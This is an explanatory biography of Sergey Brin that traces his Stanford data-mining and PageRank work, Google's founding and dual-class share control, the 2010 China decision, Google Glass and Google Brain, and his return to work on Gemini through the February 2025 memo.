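# Sergey Brin's career, from Stanford research to Google and Gemini

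## Stanford research and the founding of Google, 1993–1998

Sergey Brin (born in Moscow in 1973) is an American computer scientist who founded Google with Larry Page in September 1998. He was president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until December 2019. Around 2023 he returned to technical work, on Google's AI models, and in 2026 he pushed the company to catch up with rival laboratories. He has sat on the board since 1998, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*.

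Alphabet is a holding company, created in 2015, that owns Google and several smaller companies. Google formed Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain. The laboratory builds Gemini, a family of large AI models that Google first released in December 2023. According to Alphabet's annual report on *Form 10-K*, all 15 of the company's products with at least half a billion users ran on Gemini models by the end of 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Brin uses in later statements, means an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

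### Education and data mining

Brin earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science at the University of Maryland in 1993 and started a PhD in computer science at Stanford the same year. A National Science Foundation graduate fellowship supported him there, and he received his master's degree in 1995. These details come from the biographical notes in Brin and Page's 1998 paper describing Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*.

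Brin never finished his doctorate. In a talk at Stanford in December 2025, published as Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025), he recalled that his adviser told him to give the company a try and come back if it failed. He said he is technically still on leave of absence.

Brin's advisers at Stanford were Jeffrey Ullman and Héctor García-Molina, one of the two professors who led the university's digital library project. By Brin's account, they occasionally asked what he was doing but set few limits. He spent part of his early years there trying to reassemble shredded documents from scans of the strips, which never fully worked. He also built a website that took pizza orders and faxed them to restaurants, and as a joke he put a Coke advertisement at the top of the page. The site failed because the restaurants rarely checked their fax machines.

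His main subject was data mining, which means searching large collections of data for patterns that nobody has specified in advance. He did some of this work with Page. Search Engine Watch's *More Brin and Page Search Related Publications* lists their joint paper on exploring very large sets of possible rules by sampling them. The clearest example of Brin's solo work is *Extracting Patterns and Relations from the World Wide Web* (1998), written for a database workshop in Valencia that March.

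The problem in that paper is to compile a list of books, as pairs of author and title, from web pages that all present them differently. Writing a separate program for each site would work for tens of sites but hardly for thousands. Brin's method, which he called DIPRE (Dual Iterative Pattern Relation Expansion), needs only a handful of known books to begin with. It then runs in a loop:

1. Find every place on the web where the author and title of a known book appear close together.
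2. For each such place, record which of the two comes first, the address of the page, the text between them, and a few characters on either side (ten, in the tests).
3. Where several of these records share the same surrounding text and the same beginning of the address, turn what they share into a pattern.
4. Search the web for everything that fits a pattern. Each match yields an author and a title, most of them new.
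5. Add the new pairs to the list and start again.

One of the first patterns, for instance, applied to part of a science-fiction site and consisted of a bold title in a list, the word "by", a name and an opening bracket. A pattern that is too general lets in pairs that are not books, which produce more bad patterns, and the errors multiply with each round. The program therefore rejected patterns whose fixed text was too short, although this meant missing some real books.

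*What can you do with a Web in your Pocket?* (1998), a survey of the Stanford web projects by Brin, Motwani and colleagues, includes the results. Brin started with five books: *The Robots of Dawn*, *Startide Rising*, *Chaos*, *Great Expectations* and *The Comedy of Errors*.

| Round | Books at the start | Occurrences found | Patterns learned | Author and title pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 199 | 3 | 4,047 |
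| 2 | 4,047 | 3,972 | 105 | 9,369 |
| 3 | 9,127 | 9,938 | 346 | 15,257 |

Between the second and third rounds, Brin deleted 242 entries that listed the author as "Conclusion", the only correction he made by hand. In a random sample of the final list, about 95% of the entries were real books, and most of the rest were articles. Roughly a quarter of the sample were real books that Amazon and several other large sites did not list.

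The growth was uneven. The five famous books turned up about 40 times each, but a search of about 5 million pages for the 4,047 books of the second round found less than one occurrence per book on average, which Brin called disappointing. For the third round he used only the roughly 156,000 pages containing the word "books", because searching the whole collection would have taken days. All three of the first patterns came from the two science-fiction novels, so the early list leaned heavily towards that genre. Still, the program went from five books to some 15,000 with one manual correction, by exploiting the repetition of information across the web.

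### PageRank and the prototype

The same survey covers PageRank and Google, and says all three projects share the idea that the web contains a great deal of information about itself. The book experiment drew that information from repetition, and PageRank draws it from links.

Search engines of the time mostly matched keywords, and as the web grew the good results drowned. In November 1997, Brin and Page reported, only one of the four leading commercial engines returned its own home page among the top ten results for its own name. One remedy was to count the links pointing to a page, as scholars count citations. But a plain count gives a link from an obscure page the same weight as a link from the front page of Yahoo, then the best-known directory of the web. PageRank gives each link a weight that depends on the score of the page it comes from. The 1998 paper defines it as follows:

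PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

PR(A) is the score of page A, and T1 to Tn are the pages that link to it. C(T1) is the number of links going out from T1. Dividing PR(T1) by C(T1) splits T1's score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. It scales down the score a page receives through links, and the term 1 − d gives every page a small minimum score.

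The definition is circular, since each score depends on other scores. The way out is to guess all the scores, put the guesses into the formula, and repeat with the results until they stop changing. Take a web of three pages. Page A links to B and C, page B links to C, and page C links to A. (The page called C has nothing to do with the C( ) of the formula.) With d = 0.85 the three equations are:

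PR(A) = 0.15 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.15 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

If every page starts at 1, the first round gives 1.00 for A, 0.575 for B and 1.425 for C. The second gives 1.36, 0.575 and 1.06. The scores fluctuate less with each round and settle at about 1.16, 0.64 and 1.19. A and B have one incoming link each, so they would tie in a simple count of links. A has a much higher PageRank score because its link comes from C, the highest-scoring page, which links only to A. B gets only half of the score that A passes on.

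Brin and Page also explained the scores intuitively. They imagined a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links, never goes back, and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a page chosen at random. A page's score is the chance of finding the surfer there. Two details in the paper do not quite fit this explanation. The paper gives d as the probability of getting bored, but in the printed formula that probability is 1 − d, or 15%. It also says the scores add up to one, but the formula makes them add up to the number of pages, here three. Dividing by three gives probabilities of about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The PageRank patent, Page's *Method for Node Ranking in a Linked Database* (2001), uses the same three-page web and has a version of the formula whose scores add up to one. With no random jumps, the scores there are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

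The method was also hard to cheat. Creating a million other pages that link to a page does little to raise its rank because, as Brin and colleagues pointed out, those pages have little score to pass on unless outsiders link to them. The protection is strongest when the random jumps lead only to chosen pages, such as a user's bookmarks.

PageRank was one part of a working search engine, and much of the 1998 paper describes getting the rest to run on university equipment. The prototype had fetched 24 million pages, or 147.8 gigabytes of text, which compressed to 53.5 gigabytes. Downloading took about nine days, with interruptions when disks filled up and servers crashed. Computing PageRank for 26 million pages took a few hours on a medium-sized workstation. Most searches took between one and ten seconds.

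For each search, the engine combined PageRank with the distance between the search words on a page, the size of the type and, most importantly, the anchor text, which is the wording of links to that page. Nearly 6,000 links led to Stanford's home page, and most of them read "Stanford University", which is good evidence of the page's subject. A search for "University" returned the home pages of ten major universities.

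Brin and Page wrote that in their experience Google gave better results than the major commercial search engines. As an example, they showed its results for "bill clinton", which included pages from the White House site, while most rival engines returned none. They also said that a true test would need a large user study, which they had not done.

In an appendix to the paper, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising, as most commercial ones were, to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." When they searched for "cellular phone" in their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would struggle to justify showing that result. They had also found that a major search engine failed to return a large airline's home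 page in a search for the airline's name, for which the airline had bought an expensive advertisement. They considered hidden bias worse, such as a small ranking bonus for friendly companies. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm."

Google began selling advertisements next to search results in 2000. In 2025 its main division, Google Services, still earned its revenue primarily from advertising, according to Alphabet. Brin therefore spent his career at a company with the incentives he had described in the appendix.

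### Who did what

Documents from the time suggest that PageRank was more Page's work than Brin's, although short accounts usually credit both founders. Stanford Engineering's *Sergey Brin*, a profile on the university's website, and NSF's *On the Origins of Google* (2004), the agency's own history, both describe the two men developing it together.

The patent names Lawrence Page as the only inventor and Stanford University as the owner. Page filed a provisional application in January 1997 and a full one a year later. In the patent, he thanked five people, Brin first, for help in "reducing the present invention to practice". In patent law, that phrase means making an invention work rather than conceiving it, and only those who conceive it count as inventors. The web page for BackRub, as the project was first called, included statistics from August 1996. On it, Page thanked two programmers,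 Scott Hassan and Alan Steremberg, for their help with the implementation, and added that Brin had been "very involved".

The author lists are consistent with this. Brin comes first on the search-engine paper, but the names there are in alphabetical order. A separate paper on PageRank, which History of Information's *PageRank is Published on Paper* dates to 29 January 1998, doesn't use alphabetical order and lists Page first, followed by Brin, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd.

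Brin and Page also had different sources of funding, according to a footnote in a survey they wrote with colleagues. Page's support came from the Stanford digital library project, which the NSF funded. Brin's came partly from the Massive Digital Data Systems programme, which US intelligence agencies ran to develop ways of handling very large databases. However, the NSF describes Brin as having worked on the digital library project too, so the division between them was not sharp.

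Brin's own account is the most generous to Page. In the 2025 talk, he gave "kudos to Larry" for focusing on the link structure of the web. He said that he had been working on data mining himself and that the two joined forces. They soon found they had something useful for search. Brin also said that four people were working on it at the time. The other two were Hassan and Steremberg, whom the 1998 paper calls critical to Google's development.

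The idea of ranking pages by their links was Page's, so PageRank is probably better described as his invention, developed with Brin, than as the equal work of both. The search engine was joint work. Brin brought experience in extracting information from large amounts of untidy text, which is most of what a search engine does apart from ranking. The papers do not record who did which part, so the two men's contributions cannot be separated more exactly.

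### Excite, the first investors and incorporation

Brin remembers first wondering whether to keep Google as an academic project, then trying to license the technology to existing internet firms before starting a company. The best-known attempt was with Excite, then the second most popular search site after Yahoo. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had backed Excite, liked the technology and made the introduction. Excite turned it down, and accounts differ on the price and the reasons.

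According to Brin, the students offered a licence for $1.6 million. Fifteen minutes later they received an email under Khosla's name, agreeing to the price but calling it a lot of "moolah". They were overjoyed until Hassan, who had forged the email, came in laughing.

BGR's *The Crazy Story Of How Larry Page Failed To Sell Google* also gives the asking price as $1.6 million, made up of $600,000 in cash, $700,000 in stock and $300,000 for Stanford, and dates the offer to 1997. Khosla countered with $750,000. Weintraub (2010), in *Excite passed up buying Google for $750,000 in 1999*, dates the offer to 1999 and treats it as a sale of the whole company, with an asking price of $1 million that Khosla talked down to $750,000. George Bell, Excite's chief executive at the time, told the Internet History Podcast that the price was $750,000 in cash plus about 1% of Excite, and he thought the year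 was 1998.

Two of these figures are compatible, since the students asked for $1.6 million and the bargaining ended at $750,000. The $1 million figure remains unexplained. The year is less certain, but Bell remembered the team as still working out of Stanford, which would put the talks before the autumn of 1998. There may also have been more than one round of talks.

Bell and Hassan gave different explanations for Excite's refusal. Bell said that his engineers ran hundreds of searches on both systems and saw little difference. Page, however, insisted that Excite replace its own search technology with his, and Bell did not want to do that to a company with hundreds of engineers. According to the journalist Steven Levy's book *In The Plex* (2011), which draws on Hassan, the Stanford results were plainly better. This was a problem because visitors who found what they wanted would leave the site,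 and Excite earned its money from visitors who stayed. Bell called this "baloney". Each man had a stake in his version. If Hassan's is right, Excite turned Google down because of the conflict between advertising and good search that Brin and Page had described in their appendix.

With no licensee, the two decided the project needed substantial funding to grow. Brin said it was "very easy" to find "angels", wealthy people who invest their own money in very young companies. One was Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He met the students at eight in the morning on the Stanford professor David Cheriton's porch and wrote a cheque for $100,000 before leaving for a nine o'clock meeting. Another early backer, Ram Shriram, joined the board in 1998 and was still on it in 2026.

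Hassan and Steremberg had left for companies of their own by then. Brin wondered in 2025 whether they had grown impatient, since he and Page took longer to decide than most students with an idea in those years. Brin and Page incorporated Google on 4 September 1998 and moved the hardware from the campus to a friend's garage in Menlo Park.

Brin left Stanford gradually. On 24 October 1998, seven weeks after Google was incorporated, he was still updating the web page of a data mining course there. The schedule he posted lists a class on PageRank on 12 November and one on DIPRE on 17 November (Brin, 1998).

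## President of Google, head of X and president of Alphabet, 1998–2019

### Offices and division of work

Brin held senior executive posts at Google and then Alphabet for 21 years, but he was never chief executive of either. Alphabet gives these dates in its 2026 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting:

| Period | Brin | Page |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 – July 2001 | President of Google and chairman of its board | Chief executive of Google |
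| July 2001 – April 2011 | President, Technology | President, Products |
| 2011 – October 2015 | President of Google (from May) | Chief executive of Google (from April) |
| October 2015 – December 2019 | President of Alphabet | Chief executive of Alphabet |

Eric Schmidt, who had run the software company Novell, was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. In the *Founders' IPO Letter*, written in 2004 when Google first sold shares to the public, Page called himself, Brin and Schmidt a "triumvirate". He wrote that they met every day, and that often one of them made a decision and briefed the others later. On important questions they talked until they agreed. Schmidt managed the vice presidents and the sales organisation. Page concentrated on engineering and product management, and Brin on engineering and business deals, so the founders' titles don't clearly show how they divided the work.

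In January 2011 Schmidt announced the end of this arrangement in Google's *An update from the Chairman* (2011). The company had grown to more than 24,000 employees, and he wanted faster decisions and clearer responsibility. Page would run Google day to day, and Schmidt would become executive chairman and deal mostly with the outside world. Brin would work on "strategic projects", particularly new products. Schmidt wrote that Brin's title would be simply Co-Founder, which conflicts with Alphabet's account that his presidency began that May. Under either title, Brin had stepped back from daily management of the main business, although the three still planned to discuss big decisions together.

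### How the founders keep control

Brin's power has depended more on his shares than on his titles. Google went public with two classes of shares, which give the same claim on the company's profits. The Class A shares it sold to the public carry one vote each, while the Class B shares that the founders and other early holders kept carry ten.

Suppose a company has 10 Class B shares with 10 votes each and 90 Class A shares with one vote each. The Class B holders own a tenth of the company but have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. They have a majority whenever they own more than one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%.

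Page told investors in 2004 that they would have little say in strategy. He argued that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He also conceded that some studies had found that share structures like Google's lower share prices.

Each time Google issued Class A shares to pay employees or buy a company, the founders' share of the votes shrank. In April 2012, in Alphabet's *2011 Founders' Letter*, Page and Brin proposed a third kind of share, Class C, with no vote. Every shareholder would receive one Class C share for each share already held, and Google could then use Class C shares for pay and acquisitions. In the example above, this doubles the number of shares to 200 without changing the votes. If the company then issues another 100 Class C shares to its staff, the Class B holders own only 20 of 300 shares, or 6.7%, but still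 have 52.6% of the votes.

A committee of independent directors had considered the idea for 15 months and recommended it. It still needed a shareholder vote, but Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, noted that Brin, Page and Schmidt supported it and together held a majority of the votes. The three accepted one limit, known as stapling. Whenever one of them sells a Class C share, he must also sell a Class B share or convert one to Class A. Otherwise they could have sold much of their stake without losing any votes. The rule lapses for the founders if their combined holding falls below a set threshold.

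Alphabet's share counts for early 2026 show how far this has gone:

| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Votes (millions) | Percentage of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,824 | 1 | 5,824 | 41.1 |
| B | 836 | 10 | 8,358 | 58.9 |
| C | 5,438 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Class B makes up 6.9% of shares and carries 58.9% of the votes. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% together. Brin owned about 359 million Class B shares. He also held about 360 million Class C shares in February 2026, according to the stock exchange filing reproduced in FinancialReports' *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). He therefore owns about 5.9% of Alphabet, and his share of the votes is more than four times as large.

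Brin cannot win a vote alone, but he and Page together can elect or remove any director, and no coalition of other shareholders can outvote them. Their voting power has grown over time. Just after the 2004 share sale, Brin, Page and Schmidt together had 37.6% of the votes. Alphabet (2026) explains in a prospectus that a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. Each Class B share that early investors sold therefore lost nine of its ten votes, which made the founders' remaining Class B shares count for more.

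Some investors have tried to change this. A shareholder resolution published in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* asked the board to move to one vote per share, perhaps over seven years. Shareholders voted on equal voting again in June 2026, but the proposal received only about 31% of the votes. It could not have passed without the founders' support.

### The decision to stop censoring search in China

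Google opened a Chinese search site, Google.cn, in January 2006 and removed results to satisfy the government's censors. According to Vascellaro's *Wall Street Journal* report *Brin Drove Google to Pull Back in China* (2010), Brin had agreed to this reluctantly. In remarks that Times Online published, he said Google had thought it could compromise its principles but ultimately provide more information to Chinese users and "perhaps make more of a difference."

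In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its network, in which the intruders stole intellectual property. Drummond set out the findings a month later in Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). The attack had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It believed this had largely failed, with the attackers reaching only two accounts and seeing subject lines but no messages. The investigation also found that, separately from this attack, outsiders had routinely entered the accounts of dozens of activists in China, the United States and Europe, most likely through phishing or malicious software on the activists' computers.

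Drummond announced that Google would no longer censor results on Google.cn, even if that meant closing the site. Talks with the Chinese government failed because the government treated self-censorship as a legal requirement. On 22 March 2010, Google began sending visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored service in Hong Kong. It planned to keep its researchers and some sales staff in mainland China.

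Brin gave his reasons that month in an interview, Salon's *Google on China* (2010). He said the hacking was the final straw, but conditions had been getting worse since the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Google was receiving far more requests to censor topics, and the authorities had blocked YouTube completely. He thought the original compromise had partly worked, because Google told users when it left out results, and Baidu, its main Chinese competitor, had adopted the same practice.

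Brin also had personal reasons. His family had left the Soviet Union when he was six. After they applied to leave, the police came to their home and his father lost his job. In an interview quoted by China Digital Times, Brin said he saw "the same earmarks of totalitarianism" in China's censorship and its surveillance of dissidents.

Vascellaro reported that Brin had pushed Google to withdraw. In his two announcements, Drummond attributed the decision only to executives in the United States, without naming them. Brin was the founder who defended the decision in public, and his interviews are consistent with Vascellaro's account, but it is less clear how the three leaders debated it among themselves.

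Some human rights activists criticized the decision because they thought Google could have achieved more by staying. Brin replied that one can always argue that a little is better than nothing, but that at some point a company has to refuse on moral grounds. Some investors complained that he had acted from personal belief. Ziegler and Smaler (2010) answered in *What Google in China shows* that every chief executive does the same. The complaint had a basis in Brin's own remarks about his childhood. But Page had warned share buyers in 2004 that Google might do things for the good of the world without an obvious short-term return, and the voting structure left them little means to object.

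### X: Google Glass and Google Brain

Most of the "strategic projects" of 2011 belonged to X, the division for experimental projects that Google had founded in 2010 and Brin oversaw. One of the first was the self-driving car project, which is now the Alphabet company Waymo. Schmidt's January announcement included a photograph, taken that day, of the three men sitting in a self-driving car.

Brin was most closely involved in Google Glass, a computer built into a spectacle frame, with a camera and a small display above the right eye. He presented it at Google's developer conference in San Francisco in June 2012. As the audience watched live video from the skydivers' headsets, skydivers wearing Glass jumped from an airship over the city and landed on the roof of the conference centre. Cyclists and climbers then relayed a device down to Brin on stage.

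Developers at the conference could order an early version for $1,500. Google began delivering it in 2013 and opened sales to the American public in May 2014, still at $1,500. The battery ran down quickly, the device had few uses, and many people disliked the idea of strangers filming them with the glasses. Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015 but later made versions for factories and other workplaces.

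At the Stanford eCorner talk in 2025, a student asked Brin how to avoid earlier mistakes, and he gave Glass as his example. He said he had "jumped the gun" and tried to sell the product before it was cheap or polished enough, thinking he was the next Steve Jobs. With a launch like that, he said, public expectations and costs rise, and the team has to deliver by a certain date whether or not the product is ready. Launching too early explains the price and the lack of polish, but more time might not have made people comfortable with the camera.

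Google Brain began inside X in 2011 and attracted much less attention at first. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, started it with his colleague Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor. They worked on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network does its task well. To teach a network to recognise cats, researchers usually needed thousands of pictures that people had labelled "cat" or "not cat".

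In *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues described the group's best-known early experiment, which used no labels. They took one frame, at 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They then trained a network to encode each image as a set of signals, only a few of them strong at once, and to rebuild the image from those signals. To do this well, a network has to learn patterns that recur across many images. This one had nine layers and about a billion connections, and training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

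The researchers then used labelled pictures to check whether any single unit responded to a particular kind of object. One unit could distinguish cat faces from other images with about 75% accuracy, a modest score, since always answering "no cat" would have been about 65% accurate. The best unit for human faces reached about 82%. The results were interesting because the network had been trained without labels for cats or faces.

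They also trained the network further on labelled images. It then picked the right category out of about 22,000 for 15.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for the best previous system. This was stronger evidence than the cat detector that large networks trained on unlabelled data could be useful.

Brin headed the division but had little to do with the research. He recalled in 2025 that he had told Dean to do whatever he wanted, and that when Dean reported that the network could tell cats from dogs, his own reaction was "oh, okay, cool." He told the story as a joke against himself and added that you have to trust your technical people. He deserves some credit for that trust and for a hiring policy that favoured people from the top research laboratories. Dean chose neural networks, and Brin said he did not see at the time how much that choice would matter.

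### The creation of Alphabet

Page announced in August 2015 that Alphabet would replace Google on the stock exchange. Google would keep search, advertising, YouTube and Android, he wrote in a letter that he and Pichai reprinted in the *2015 Founders' Letter*. Businesses far from the internet, such as the health companies Life Sciences and Calico, would become Google's sister companies. X and the investment arms would also be separate from Google.

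Each Alphabet company would have its own chief executive, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google's products and engineering, took over Google. Page and Brin would choose the chief executives, set their pay and decide how much money each business received. Alphabet would also report Google's results separately from the other businesses' results, so investors could see for the first time how much the newer ventures cost.

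Page said he and Brin created Alphabet mainly because unrelated businesses would be easier to manage if they ran independently, and Google would be "cleaner and more accountable" without them. He also thought companies grow comfortable making small improvements, and he wanted room to start new things.

Every Google share became an Alphabet share with the same rights, so the founders kept all their votes. The change completed Brin's move of 2011, leaving him with formal responsibility for the whole group but no part in running Google day to day. Google Brain had by then moved from X, Brin's own division, into Google, so the company's main AI research was now under Pichai.

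### The founders' letter of April 2018

Page and Brin had promised in 2004 to take turns writing an annual letter to shareholders. Brin wrote Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2018, and devoted much of it to AI. He called its revival "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime." He wrote that neural networks were a forgotten footnote in computer science when he and Page started Google, but that the company now used them to translate more than 100 languages, caption a billion videos and help doctors diagnose eye disease caused by diabetes.

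Brin attributed the change partly to faster computing. The processors Google used in its first year performed about 100 million arithmetic operations per second. The graphics chips it used in 2018 performed about 20 trillion, or 200,000 times as many, and its own AI chips performed up to 180 trillion. Brin thought these faster chips had made machine learning possible and that machine learning was now the main reason to keep improving them.

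He then asked how AI would affect jobs, whether people could understand what the systems were doing internally, and whether the systems were fair, might manipulate people, and were safe. His safety concerns included both science-fiction fears about sentient machines and practical matters such as testing self-driving cars. He wrote that serious research was under way on all of these questions, and that technology companies, which had historically been "wide-eyed and idealistic", needed to proceed with responsibility, care and humility.

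Brin's letter to shareholders came at an awkward time. Regulators in Europe and Washington were examining Google's market power and its use of personal data, and employees were arguing over the company's AI work for the Pentagon. Bergen (2018), in *Alphabet's Brin Stresses Humility in Midst of Big Tech Backlash*, noted that Brin listed four Alphabet efforts on AI safety and ethics but did not directly address the Pentagon dispute. The letter shows that he took the risks of AI seriously enough to raise them with shareholders, but it is less useful as a guide to how he wanted Alphabet to handle them, because he avoided the case his employees were arguing about.

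### Resignation in December 2019

On 3 December 2019 Page and Brin gave up their posts at Alphabet, effective immediately, and Pichai became chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. In the letter published by Alphabet (2019), the founders wrote that the group no longer needed "two CEOs and a President." They said that with Google now 21, they should act like proud parents, offering advice and love "but not daily nagging." They planned to keep talking to Pichai regularly, especially about subjects they cared about.

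Brin kept his seat on the board and his Class B shares, so resigning did not reduce his voting power. He also remained an employee, with a salary of one dollar a year as of 2025. In 2026 he still sat on the board's executive committee, whose other members were Pichai and Page, its chair.

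## Return to technical work on Gemini, 2023–2025

### Why and when he came back

Brin had planned to spend his retirement studying physics in cafés, but the pandemic soon closed them. In his December 2025 Stanford talk, he recalled "stewing" at home, feeling himself "spiraling" and losing his sharpness. When a few employees started going back to Google's offices some months into the pandemic, Brin joined them occasionally, then spent more and more of his time on what later became Gemini. He told the Stanford eCorner audience that he valued having a "technical creative outlet" and that staying retired would have been a big mistake.

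Brin gave no dates for his visits to the office, but his account suggests that they began in 2020 or 2021. That is too early for Gemini, since he described the programme as two years old in February 2025. He was probably following Google's AI research in the office before Gemini existed. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, Lichtenberg (2026) dates the reopening of the offices to 2023, which doesn't fit Brin's account.

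Most press accounts of Brin's return start later, when Google's rival OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Page and Brin had met Google's executives several times in December to discuss a response. Forbes reported that on 24 January Brin had requested access to the code of LaMDA, Google's chatbot model at the time, apparently his first such request in years. 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'* also dates his more active role to early 2023.

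By the summer of 2023, Brin was in the office three or four days a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report from that year cited in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He worked with the researchers, held weekly discussions of new AI research and had a say in some hiring.

Brin returned gradually, and early 2023 is the best date for the start of his regular work on Google's models. Boredom explains his first visits, and ChatGPT explains why he went from visiting occasionally to coming in most of the working week.

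### Google's late start

ChatGPT was built on the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. It handles a passage of text by calculating how much each word matters to the meaning of every other, and nearly all large language models now use it. Brin said at Stanford that Google "for sure messed up" by not taking the paper seriously enough. He said the company invested too little in the computing power to build much larger Transformers and was "too scared" to release the results because "chatbots say dumb things." OpenAI made that investment and released its chatbot, which Brin called a "super smart insight". He added that some of the people responsible, such as Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google.

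Brin reasonably said "we" throughout, since he and Page set the budgets of Alphabet's companies until 2019. But Pichai oversaw Google's AI research, and Brin did not say who had argued for or against spending more.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, has described a similar shortage of computing power. Lichtenberg reported that Hassabis told Fortune that by 2023 even Google did not have enough for two separate projects to build the most advanced models. This was one reason for merging Google Brain with DeepMind.

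When a student asked Brin what would happen once AI companies ran out of data and computing power, however, he said that better algorithms had contributed more to progress than scale over the past decade. He described extra computing power as the dessert after the main course and vegetables of algorithmic work. He compared AI's progress with work on the N-body problem, which is to calculate how many objects move under each other's gravity. Computers became vastly faster between the 1950s and the 1990s, but a chart he saw as a graduate student showed that the methods for solving the problem had improved even more.

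This is slightly at odds with his regret about underinvestment. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that Google already had the better algorithm in 2017 but lacked the hardware to exploit it and the willingness to release a flawed product. Google also had strengths that a newer company could not quickly copy. Brin listed the research that began at Google Brain, data centres on a scale few others had, and AI chips that Google had been designing for about 12 years.

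### Work on the models

In May 2025 Brin joined Hassabis on stage at I/O, Google's developer conference, for an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Brin said he was in the office nearly every day with the people building Gemini's text models. They worked on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, and on post-training, the later stages that shape how it behaves. Brin also looked in on other projects, such as the video model Veo. He said he enjoyed being deep in the technical details and was free to do so because Hassabis was running the laboratory. He also said that no computer scientist should be retired at such a time.

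Others have confirmed that the work was technical. Hassabis said in February 2026 that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming". Brin sometimes filed code requests himself, according to The New York Times' *Google's Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025). At Stanford he described talking to an unreleased version of Gemini while driving, for instance about how much power a data centre would need and what it would cost. He advised the students to wait a few weeks before trying this, because the public version still ran on an "ancient model" that he found a little embarrassing.

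Google credits Brin in its technical reports, but the credits give little detail about his work. The first report, *Gemini* (2023), which Google revised as late as May 2025, lists well over 1,000 people by role. Brin is a "core contributor", defined as someone with "significant impact throughout the project". This ranks above "contributor", the term for people who were only partly involved. He is not among the leads, who were responsible for the whole project or for particular areas such as data, safety and infrastructure. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals were the overall technical leads.

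Pichai appears only among the people thanked for their support, so Brin's credit was not simply a courtesy to the company's bosses. The list is good evidence that Google counted Brin as a member of the team throughout. But the people who drew it up worked for a company that he and Page control, so it is weak evidence of how much his work mattered.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) is even less informative. It names more than 3,000 people, including operations staff, in a single list without giving their roles. Brin's name comes near the top, but its position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. Google describes the order as random, although somebody arranged the first 43 names so that their initials spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash".

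Brin's part in recruitment is easier to identify. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, an example of the timidity that Brin later criticised. Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google licensed that company's technology in a deal that also brought him back to work on Gemini. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal cost about $2.7 billion and that Brin had helped secure Shazeer's return.

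### The image generator

In February 2024, users found that Gemini's image generator produced historically absurd pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped it from making pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The system had also begun refusing some harmless requests.

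Brin gave a talk on the newer model Gemini 1.5 Pro on 2 March, according to *Google DeepMind Gemini*, an online guide to the models. Asked about the pictures, he said Google had "definitely messed up". He blamed a lack of thorough testing and said people were right to be upset. Better testing would probably have caught the worst pictures, but it would not have settled how cautious the system ought to be, a question Brin took up a year later.

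### The memo of February 2025

On the evening of 26 February 2025, Brin posted a memo to the employees working on Gemini. The New York Times reported it first, and the full text appeared in The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Brin wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely" and that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts, and he went on to give nine pieces of advice.

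Brin considered programming a model's most important skill because he expected AGI to arrive when AI began to improve itself, at first with a lot of human help. In his view, the model had to work on Google's own code, and staff should use Google's AI to become the most efficient programmers and AI scientists in the world. He pursued this idea much further in 2026.

Brin called 60 hours a week, equivalent to five 12-hour days, "the sweet spot of productivity". He warned that people who work much longer can burn out or lose their creativity, and complained that a small number "put in the bare minimum to get by" and demoralised everyone else. Catherine Eadie, who teaches about mental health at work, called a 60-hour week "burnout waiting to happen" in a LinkedIn post, while other commenters replied that successful people have always worked long hours. Some Google employees pointed out to The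 Verge that Brin and Page had themselves retired in 2019, arguably leaving the company without direction just before the AI boom.

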